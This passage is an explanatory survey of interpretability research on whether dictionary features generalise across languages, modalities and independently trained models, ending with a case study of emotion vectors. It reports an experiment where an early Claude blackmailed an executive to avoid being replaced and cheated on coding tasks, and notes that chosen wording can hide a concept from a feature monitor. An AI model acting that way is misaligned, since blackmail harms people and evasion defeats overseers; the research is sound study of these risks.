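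## Does a feature follow the concept across wording, languages and modalities?

Translation would have shown that the "coffee" feature responds to the letters "coff" and not to the drink. The German words for coffee and coffin are "Kaffee" and "Sarg". A feature for the drink should be active only on "Kaffee", while a feature for the spelling should be active on neither word. If one feature is active on "small", the French "petit", the Chinese "小" and a picture of something tiny, no single spelling or token explains it. But the model might have translated "petit" into English first, or the feature might respond to something else that the inputs share.

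### Changing one word

The smallest change in wording is a single token. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the token that would most disturb a short text's active dictionary features when it replaced an existing token or was added at the end. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. After one such change, the text kept about 20 to 30 per cent of its most active features. When they targeted particular active features, they could switch off about 90 per cent of them.

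The model's own activations seemed to change much less. Linear probes for broad topics, such as whether a request was harmful or a headline was about business, missed the topic at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the attack. The increase was below 2 points in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Li and colleagues conclude that dictionary features are fragile, but the probes tested only one broad topic at a time. Replacing "bank" with "bakery" in a headline leaves it about business but should change many features. The method also measures change in meaning by the number of changed tokens, although adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

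The team also ran a test closer to ordinary rewording, in which a language model wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, between 66 and 73 per cent of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the individual features the team tracked switched on or off. Strong features therefore seem to stay active under ordinary rewording, but someone who wants to hide a concept from a monitor can choose words that keep its feature inactive.

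### One antonym in three languages

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, using prompts that had no tokens in common. They traced the features that influenced the answer and found three parts that they could replace separately:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Synonym" features for "antonym" features | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
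| Word | "Hot" features for "small" features | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | Another language's features | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. However, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activity, so this result has the usual weakness of strong steering. The sharing was also incomplete. Of 27 features in the groups the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important influences on all three answers.

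To see how general this was, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. They divided the number of features active on both texts by the number active on either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger fraction of its features across languages than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. This suggests that sharing grows with model size, although the researchers compared only two models.

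The baseline accounts for features that any two paragraphs would share, such as those for full stops. It doesn't account for names and numbers, which translators usually keep. Claude also wrote the translations, which may follow the original more closely than a French or Chinese author would.

### Grammar in 23 languages

Grammatical concepts are a harder test because languages mark them in very different ways. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe on activations from the middle layer and found the 32 dictionary features that most influenced the probe's answer. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50 per cent, or about 21 shared features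 for two lists. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the studied languages that mark it.

Removing every feature that appeared on at least two languages' lists reduced the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61 per cent on average, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64 per cent. Different concepts, which Campbell and Fiske's method also requires comparing, had an average overlap of only 13.9 per cent, so the features are not just ones that affect every grammatical probe. Masculine gender and singular number did share 40.6 per cent of their features, but many languages mark both with the same word or ending.

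These ablations show what the probes depend on, which may not be what Llama uses. The team therefore set one shared feature at a time to a chosen value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted property of the translation (tense, number or gender) and rarely changed the other two. But for some concepts, changing a single feature often failed, and the team had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language. Some features that mattered to a probe had little effect on what Llama wrote.

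The dictionaries may have exaggerated the sharing across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them mainly on English text, so the dictionaries may describe Turkish, for example, with features learned from English and miss features specific to Turkish, such as those for its word endings. The team checked that the dictionaries reconstructed other languages well, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

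### Moving a concept between translation prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, avoided dictionaries and used activation patching. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt that asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another that asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

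| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the patch changed the output language but not the concept. Llama therefore determines the output language at that position before it adds the concept. It is still unclear whether the model represents the concept separately from the input language, or represents something like "book-in-German" and translates that directly.

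To decide, the team averaged the activations for the same concept from prompts with five input languages, and put the average in place of the word to be translated. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a part $z_C$ for the concept and a part $z_{\ell_i}$ for the language. Then the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

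Averaging activations across languages preserves the concept while blurring language-specific information. Patching this average into Llama made the correct Chinese word more likely than patching from a single language did. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such gain. If concept and language were entangled, Llama should not have been able to translate the cross-language average. Several other models, including Aya 23 8B, also did better with that average.

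Shared spelling cannot explain the answers, because Dumas and colleagues counted only words whose first tokens differed between the languages. But they tested only simple concepts, not words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no equivalent in many languages. A model that turns every word into English could also produce this result, because "Buch", "boek" and "libro" would all become something like the English "book", and their average would still be "book".

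### Is the shared space English?

The main evidence for an English pivot comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an activation from an earlier layer. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, used it on Llama 3 8B as the model processed 1,000 Chinese passages. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, English text instead passed through a stage closer to Chinese. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes Japanese-focused models that also default to their dominant language.

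The lens can show English even when the shared representation isn't specific to any language. Suppose a direction for smallness raises the score of "small" by 3 and the scores of "petit" and "小" by 2 each, and a later signal adds 2 to the score of every French word. Before that signal arrives, the lens shows "small". Afterwards it shows "petit", which now scores 4 to the English word's 3, although the model never translated anything. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers found that the shared features for "large" in Claude 3.5 Haiku often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. They concluded that the features are multilingual but English is the default output.

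The choice of lens also affects which language appears to dominate. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares the ordinary lens with a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. In later layers, the ordinary lens gave more probability to English, while the tuned lens favoured the languages of the task. Neither lens is neutral, and the tuned lens may make the final language appear in earlier layers that don't represent it.

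Models without a dominant language are a better control. BLOOM was trained on a fairly balanced mixture of languages, and Wu and colleagues found no clear pivot language in its middle layers. Its activations were still more alike for English and Chinese translations than for unrelated sentences, so similarity across languages does not require an English pivot. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models retrained with different shares of English share representations across languages, and that the training mixture affects the form of those representations.

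Researchers could also look for the particular errors that a pivot through English words would produce. English uses "light" for both the French "léger" (not heavy) and "clair" (not dark). A feature that follows the English word should be active on both, while one that follows the concept of low weight should be active only on "léger".

An agent can act alike in two languages because it translated the task first, so matching behaviour is not enough to show a shared feature. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that could call a translation tool. Removing the tool made the agents' behaviour less consistent across languages in the three models that relied on it heavily, but not in the one that used it least. This effect appeared only after the researchers controlled for length. In the raw figures, removing the tool seemed to make behaviour more consistent.

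### Features that follow the full stops

A feature can be active in many languages and still be unrelated to the concept being studied. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five models school mathematics problems in six languages and, for each model, kept only the problems it solved in all six. They trained TopK dictionaries with 128 active features and counted how many of these were active in both languages of a pair at the same distance from the end of the reasoning. They trained a second set with an extra reward for similar activity on the same problem.

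| Model | Features shared, ordinary dictionary | Layers where the extra reward made features more interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |

Some of the most consistently shared features were active on end-of-sentence punctuation or on the verb that introduces the answer. Others marked steps in the reasoning. These features may well help the model organise a solution, but they don't show that it represents a mathematical idea the same way in Russian and French.

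The last column comes from a test that replaced the values of the shared features with those from the same problem in another language and measured how much the model's next prediction changed. The control used values from a different problem. Values from the same problem disrupted the prediction less in 12 of 14 comparisons, so some of the overlap does relate to the problem. With Gemma's ordinary dictionary, though, the two kinds of replacement were almost equally disruptive, which suggests that much of its 90 per cent overlap has little to do with the problem.

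The second set of dictionaries made activity more similar across languages at nearly every layer, but made the features more interchangeable at only 39 of 78 layers. So when a dictionary's training rewarded invariance, finding it is weak evidence about what the model represents.

Llama's low figure is also weak evidence that it represents its languages separately. The model wrote its reasoning separately in each language, so two tokens at the same distance from the end may belong to different reasoning steps. Brinkmann and colleagues found far more sharing between languages in a larger Llama model, but they compared only the features that mattered most for a given grammatical concept.

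### Pictures, sounds and drawings made of text

Images share no wording with text, so they seem to offer a cleaner test. In 2024, Anthropic found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was also active on images of the bridge. Anthropic had trained the dictionary only on text, so the link between text and images must have come from Claude. But a few matching images don't show how often the feature fails to activate on the bridge or activates on something else. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that even in text, most of the feature's activity is unrelated to the bridge.

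Wu and colleagues tested larger samples in models that combine text with images or sound. In the middle layers, activations for an image were closer to those for its own caption than to those for other captions, and the same was true of sound clips and their labels. When LLaVA processed plain coloured images, the word nearest to an image patch's activation was the colour's name up to about 20 per cent of the time. That is far above chance for a choice from the whole vocabulary, but most patches were still closer to some other word.

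Wu and colleagues then tested whether a second model, Chameleon, used this shared space. They showed it a picture containing two colours, replaced the activations for one of them with the vector for the name of a third colour, and asked which colours were in the picture. If the inserted vector had merely made the model more likely to say the third colour's name, it should have interfered with both answers. They report that such interventions reliably changed the output as intended, which is better evidence that the model uses the shared space than similarity alone.

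A model can share features between pictures and text at one stage and still process the two differently at others. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) finds that vision-language models use different components for equivalent tasks in the two modalities. Swapping the components that handle the question or produce the answer preserved performance, but swapping those that handle the image or text data reduced it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also reports distinct visual circuits for mathematical reasoning.

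A concept could even be common to both modalities without having a common direction. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) describes the vectors for an image and its matching text as

$$x_{\text{image}} = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{\text{text}} = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

The strength $z_i$ of each concept is the same in both modalities, but its directions $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ may differ. A dictionary could then learn one feature for pictures of dogs and another for the word "dog". These features would still be connected through the shared strength $z_i$, even if neither were active in both modalities. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that imposing structure on a dictionary's visual features makes features more consistent between images and text.

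Drawings made of text fall between text and images. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a feature that is active on the eyes of a face built from keyboard characters, on eyes in the code for a drawing, and on prose about eyes in several languages. The characters that stand for an eye have nothing in common with the word, so spelling cannot explain why the feature is active on both. Anthropic asks readers to treat these findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

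### Controls for a pass and for a failure

Each way of producing invariance without the intended concept calls for a different control:

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The texts share names, numbers or other tokens | Use scripts with no tokens in common, or change the meaning while keeping the words |
| The texts share punctuation or layout | Keep the format and change the content |
| The model pivots through English words | Use meanings that English merges and another language separates |
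| The model has learned pairs of translations | Use new combinations that are unlikely to have appeared with a translation |
| The test translations imitate the original | Use texts that native speakers wrote independently on the same subject |
| The dictionary's training rewarded invariance | Use an ordinary dictionary and swap the features' values |

Wu and colleagues ran a version of the first control. They compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal descriptions of who did what, then swapped the two names in the description, which made it false without changing which words it contained. In most of the models they tested, activations for the sentence were closer to those for the true description than to those for the false one, though BLOOM did little better than chance.

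Memorised translation pairs are harder to rule out, because the training text of a large model contains many translations and captions. The model may have memorised that "petit" goes with "small" without learning anything that extends to new cases. But a shared representation is no less real for being learned from translations and captions, since people learn second languages in much the same way. *The Same but Different* includes models trained only on English or only on Chinese, which cannot have learned from translations between the two, and finds evidence of common circuits for grammatical processes that the languages share.

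A failure to carry over is just as ambiguous, because the model may lack the concept in the second language, the feature dictionary may have split it by language, or the concept may really differ between the languages. Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, so a feature for one German case may have no single Finnish counterpart. Sometimes a feature's activation should change under translation. The sun is feminine in German ("die Sonne") and masculine in French ("le soleil"), so a feature for feminine nouns should be active on the first and inactive on the second. A feature active on both would be more invariant, but the label "feminine" would be wrong.

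## Do independently trained models arrive at the same concepts?

A feature for "small" that works in English, French and Chinese could be peculiar to one model. Comparing models trained by different groups is a harder test, because the starting weights, the architecture and often the training text all differ. Many researchers expect such models to agree. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training objectives and whether they learn from text or images. The name compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real objects.

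Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which a camera and a writer record the same events. A model that learns to tell which observations occur close together ends up with vectors that satisfy

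$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the chance that the two observations occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. If every picture has exactly one description and the reverse, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text, so both models learn the same similarities. Real captions leave a lot out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated, and points out that the one-to-one assumption already makes the similarities identical in every modality.

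### Two measures that can disagree

Activations from two models may have different lengths, so nobody can compare their directions entry by entry. Researchers instead show both models the same items and compare how each model arranges them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this globally. Let $K_A$ be the table of dot products between every pair of items' activations in model A, after subtracting the average activation, and $K_B$ the same for model B. Then

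$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_A(i,j)\,K_B(i,j)}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two tables are proportional. Nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. It finds the $k$ other items closest to each item in each model, computes the share that the two lists have in common, and averages this share over all items.

Suppose that three models each represent eight words by a single number:

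| Model | cat | dog | horse | cow | car | van | boat | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 3 | 4 | 23 | 24 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 24 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in A and B, so their overlap at $k = 1$ is 1. But in B the cow is next to the boat, and the CKA between A and B is only 0.09. In C, animals and vehicles are separated as they are in A, and the CKA between A and C is 0.98. However, no word has the same nearest neighbour in C as in A, so their overlap is 0.

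Huh and colleagues mainly used neighbour overlap with $k = 10$, on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the images. But the highest score was only 0.16, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

### What converges?

Researchers have since disagreed about whether the trend survives better measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways larger models can look more alike by accident. CKA between two unrelated sets of random vectors is above zero, and it rises as the vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

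To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, recomputed the best match many times, and took a high percentile $c$ of the results as the level that chance could explain. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right)$$

Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The study's conclusion, named the Aristotelian hypothesis, is that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on their overall layout.

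*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items (the minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this measure also rose with model size, and its correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. The trend flattened for both the local and the global measure when a shared neighbour or link counted only if the two models also roughly agreed on the distance. The paper concludes that models converge on relations between items and much less on distances.

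Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute both readings in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The shortest network always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of those that vision and language models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one.

Their objection to the calibration is more serious. The chance level for CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, so the layer with the most dimensions largely determines $c$, even if the best match lies elsewhere. Suppose that the best match rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.55 in a large one, while $c$ rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The calibrated score then falls from 0.29 to 0.25. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in some families of language models but not in others. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models:

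| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. Global convergence is therefore still an open question, and the evidence on either side is thin because two of the families had only three model sizes each. The local trend can also depend on preprocessing. For BLOOMZ at mid-depth, replacing the usual preprocessing with only rescaling each vector to length 1 changed the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

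The overlap also depends on how many items are compared. With only 1,024 captions, a caption's nearest neighbours may be about different things, because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between a language model and a vision model at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so two language models have far more in common with each other than the cross-modal scores suggest. Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours among millions is a much finer test than ten among a thousand, which at least partly explains the fall. Koepke and colleagues agree that the overlap holds steady if $k$ grows with the collection. They take this to mean that language and vision models share broad categories but arrange the details differently,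 which seems the safest reading.

### Matching single features

None of this establishes that two models share a particular feature. Two different dictionaries can exactly reconstruct the same activations, as in the punctuation example. One model could also lack a rare concept with hardly any effect on a score averaged over thousands of captions.

The direct approach is to train a dictionary for each model separately and then pair features that are active on the same tokens. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. *Towards Universality* (2024) applies the approach to Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. For each of 24,576 Pythia features in a layer, it finds the Mamba feature whose activity correlates best with it over a million tokens. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues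 (2026) say in *SharedSAE* that such matching recovers only partial correspondences.

Those partial matches are hard to interpret without two baselines. The first is how often features recur between two dictionaries for the same model, since a feature that disappears when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed is unlikely to appear in another model. The second is how often features match when one uses a randomised model, where features for single words would probably still have matches.

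Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compare models without pairing their features. They look at how each model arranges items by their active dictionary features, and find that this arrangement often agrees better across models than the arrangement by the original activations. They suggest that models agree on which attributes an item has but weight those attributes differently. Items that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every model, while the exact distances would vary, which fits the pattern Gröger and colleagues found.

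### Dictionaries that force agreement

Researchers can avoid matching features between models by training one dictionary for several models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one numbering of features, so feature 500 is supposed to mean the same thing in every model. In universal sparse autoencoders, an early design for vision models, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch, and every model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from the result.

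Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, went further and made every model use the same active features. Their method adds up the models' scores for each feature and keeps the $k$ features with the highest totals. Suppose that $k = 1$ and the scores are as follows:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 5 |

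Alone, A would choose feature 1 and B would choose feature 3. Under the joint rule both use feature 2, so their measured agreement would be perfect. SPARC also trains each model's features to reconstruct the other models' activations, which favors features the models share over those only one of them needs.

SPARC reached a concept-alignment score of 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for universal sparse autoencoders. However, its joint rule makes all three input streams (two vision encoders and a text encoder) use the same features, so no feature can be in use in only two of them. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues let each stream choose its own features, 48.8 per cent of the features were in use in only two streams. The high score is encouraging for anyone who wants a common vocabulary for several models, but it is weak evidence that the models already had one.

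SharedSAE reduces this problem. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). In half of the training steps, a single model determined the active features for all four, so that each could learn to select features alone. When they then tested the models separately, about 59 of the 128 active features per token were the same in all four. SPARC's features had correlated more strongly than SharedSAE's when the models selected features jointly, but less strongly when each selected them alone, so much of SPARC's agreement had come from the joint selection.

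Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training still rewards models for choosing the same features and giving them similar strengths, two of their three signs of sharing. It does not directly reward the third, that a feature's description fits every model. Descriptions often did fit across models, although only about a tenth of those written for the shared features were clear enough to pass the paper's main test. The features' effects matched less well. On Arad and colleagues' scores for what a feature detects and what it makes the model write, correlations between models averaged 0.52 and 0.48, respectively.

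Their best evidence comes from models added later. They froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Qwen3.5-2B. Three quarters of this model's blocks use a different kind of attention from an ordinary transformer's. The frozen dictionary explained 97 per cent as much of the variance as a dictionary made for Qwen3.5 alone. But the new encoder learned to predict which features were active for the original four models, which makes it much like a large set of linear probes. This shows that Qwen3.5's activations contain the information needed to predict those features, but leaves open whether Qwen3.5 divides that information into the same units. Adding a model with random weights in the same way would show how much of the result depends on what the models have learned.

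### Natural latents

If independently trained models do learn the same concepts, the natural abstraction hypothesis may explain why. The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested in 2021 that the physical world favours certain high-level concepts, and that a wide range of minds, human or artificial, will learn them. Most details of a system make no difference far away from it. A room's heating bill, for instance, depends on the temperature but not on the position of each molecule.

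Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of this precise. A latent is a quantity that an agent infers instead of observing directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of what an agent observes. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: either part is enough by itself to determine $\Lambda$.

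In symbols, for the exact case,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

A bag holds two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 200 times. The kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent over the first hundred tosses and the second hundred, because either hundred is enough to identify it almost with certainty, and once it is known, the first hundred tosses don't help predict the rest.

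Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem, from 2025, concerns two agents that make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents. If one agent's latent $\Lambda$ is natural, it is a function of any latent $\Gamma$ that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the other agent. In the exact case, the proof is short. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Gamma$. But $\Lambda$ can be computed from either one alone, and two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so $\Gamma$ determines $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, and that no weaker conditions guarantee translation without further assumptions.

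If language models met these conditions, two models with different designs would have to contain the same natural latents, and researchers could expect such a concept to reappear in the next model. The theorem guarantees only that the second model contains the information in $\Lambda$. It does not imply that the model has a direction or a dictionary feature for $\Lambda$, because $\Gamma$ could mix $\Lambda$ with many other things. The result also depends on how one divides the observations into parts. And since language models observe text, their natural latents would be those of text, which may reflect how people talk as much as how the world is.

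### Other reasons for agreement

Models may also agree because they learned from much of the same material, since most large language models train on overlapping parts of the internet. Koepke and colleagues would expect this overlap to produce the broad agreement between image and text models. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more about common words than rare ones, and that the discrepancy shrinks roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency. This result fits both explanations, because more examples should improve a model's estimates whether they come from shared text or from a shared world.

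Comparing models trained on different data helps test whether their similarity comes from shared data. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which researchers connected the first layers of a vision model trained on one image collection to the last layers of a model trained on another, using a simple learned map. The combined model still performed well. Huh and colleagues also derived colour similarities separately from which colours occur together in images and which colour words occur together in text. Both results resembled human colour perception. Shared text cannot explain the result from images, but people's choices of what to photograph may have influenced it. Colour is also a favourable case for finding such agreement.

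Architecture and training are easier to vary. Comparing Pythia with Mamba changes the architecture, as does adding Qwen3.5 to SharedSAE. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, two different contrastive training objectives lead to the same ordering of all distances but not to the same distances. They also tested small linear autoencoders, using data from the same source throughout. None of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size without a penalty on large weights, but agreement was reliable from about 4,000 examples onwards when the penalty was added. A routine training choice alone decided whether these models converged, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting disagreement between models.

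The hardest explanation to exclude is that language already contains human categories. A model trained on millions of uses of the word "bridge" could learn to represent bridges even if nothing about the physical world singled them out, and so could every other model trained on English. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to build systems that resemble people. Models that learn an environment without words cannot get their categories from language. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that such models converge when they learn the same environment, within limits set by their architecture. A stricter experiment would describe one simulated world in two invented languages that divide it up differently, and train a model on each. If the models' features followed the simulated objects rather than the vocabulary, the world would be a better explanation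 than language.

### One model's concepts

A model can depend on a concept that no other model shares, as BERT may do with its word-overlap shortcut. Finding the same feature in many models also does not prove that any of them has the concept the feature is labeled with, since they may all have learned the same correlate. Some of the models may never use the feature. Landau and Keren warn that the Platonic hypothesis could lead researchers to mistake spurious correlations for representations, and they recommend studying what models do with their states in particular tasks.

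## A worked case: claims that a model represents deception or an emotion

People largely agree on which texts are about a bridge, so the label "bridge" is fairly easy to check. "Deception" and "desperation" are harder to check, because a text may mention such a state, depict someone in it, or come from a writer who is in it. Two studies depend on such labels. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered "deception" features in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B while asking the model whether it was conscious. Neither study ran every test, but other researchers have run some of the missing ones.

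### How Anthropic found its emotion vectors

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to write short stories in which characters experience each of 171 emotions. The method, which Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes in detail, needs no dictionary. The 205,200 stories use the same 100 topics for every emotion, so differences in topic should cancel out. For each emotion $e$, the team averaged the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average over all the emotions:

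$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{h}_k$$

The team also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues from the vectors. The axis along which the resulting vectors differed most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are (valence). The next axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how agitated or calm they are (arousal).

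To test whether the emotion vectors respond to more than emotional wording, the researchers gave Claude prompts that differed only in a number. When the prompt gave a higher dose of Tylenol that the user had taken, the "afraid" vector was more active and the "calm" vector was less active. This rules out the possibility that the "afraid" vector only detects words such as "scared", but a vector that represented danger would show the same pattern.

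The best-known experiment put Claude in charge of a fictional company's email. Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Steering with the "desperate" representation raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" representation lowered it. Without steering, activation of the "desperate" representation rose sharply as Claude reasoned about its deadline and chose blackmail, then fell when it returned to routine email.

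Anthropic notes that the released model rarely blackmails anyone, and that none of the results show whether a model feels anything. Hollowell quotes further limits from the full paper, in which the researchers were not certain that the vectors capture "all or only the emotion concepts we intend" and warned that stories may be biased towards stereotyped emotions. A separate probe for a character's lasting mood failed, since the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

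### The emotion vectors under test

Hollowell repeated the vector analysis, but not the steering, on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has no assistant training. In the table, "not reported" means neither Anthropic's summary nor Hollowell's paper includes such a test.

| Test | Result | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Not reported | Averaging has no seed; the equivalent is a new set of stories for the same model | Hollowell |
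| Width or architecture | Passed for valence, failed for arousal | With 27 emotions in place of 171, arousal's typical correlation in Gemma fell from 0.67 to 0.43 | Hollowell |
| Random baseline | Passed for activity; not reported for steering | Gemma's vectors peaked on numbers, punctuation, spaces or function words 51.5% of the time, random directions 66.0% | Hollowell |
| Probe agreement | Not reported | The vectors already come from labelled texts, so the missing comparison is with a dictionary | Anthropic |
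| Steering and ablation | Steering passed; ablation not reported | "Desperate" and "calm" moved blackmail and cheating on coding tasks in opposite directions | Anthropic |
| Language or wording | Wording passed; language not reported | "Afraid" followed the Tylenol dose | Anthropic |
| Other models | Passed for valence, failed for arousal | Valence correlation of 0.72 in Gemma; arousal emerged only in later layers and with the full list | Hollowell |
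| Discriminant | Passed for the two axes, failed for similar words | Each axis had almost no correlation with the other's ratings, but many fear vectors shared their top passages | Hollowell |

Much like the width of a dictionary, the number of emotion words is the analyst's choice and changes what appears. The valence result holds across different numbers of words. However, Hollowell also found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token embeddings, before the first layer had run, so part of the result comes from which words the stories use. For arousal, the correlation in the embeddings was only 0.18, which suggests that Gemma's layers compute most of the arousal signal.

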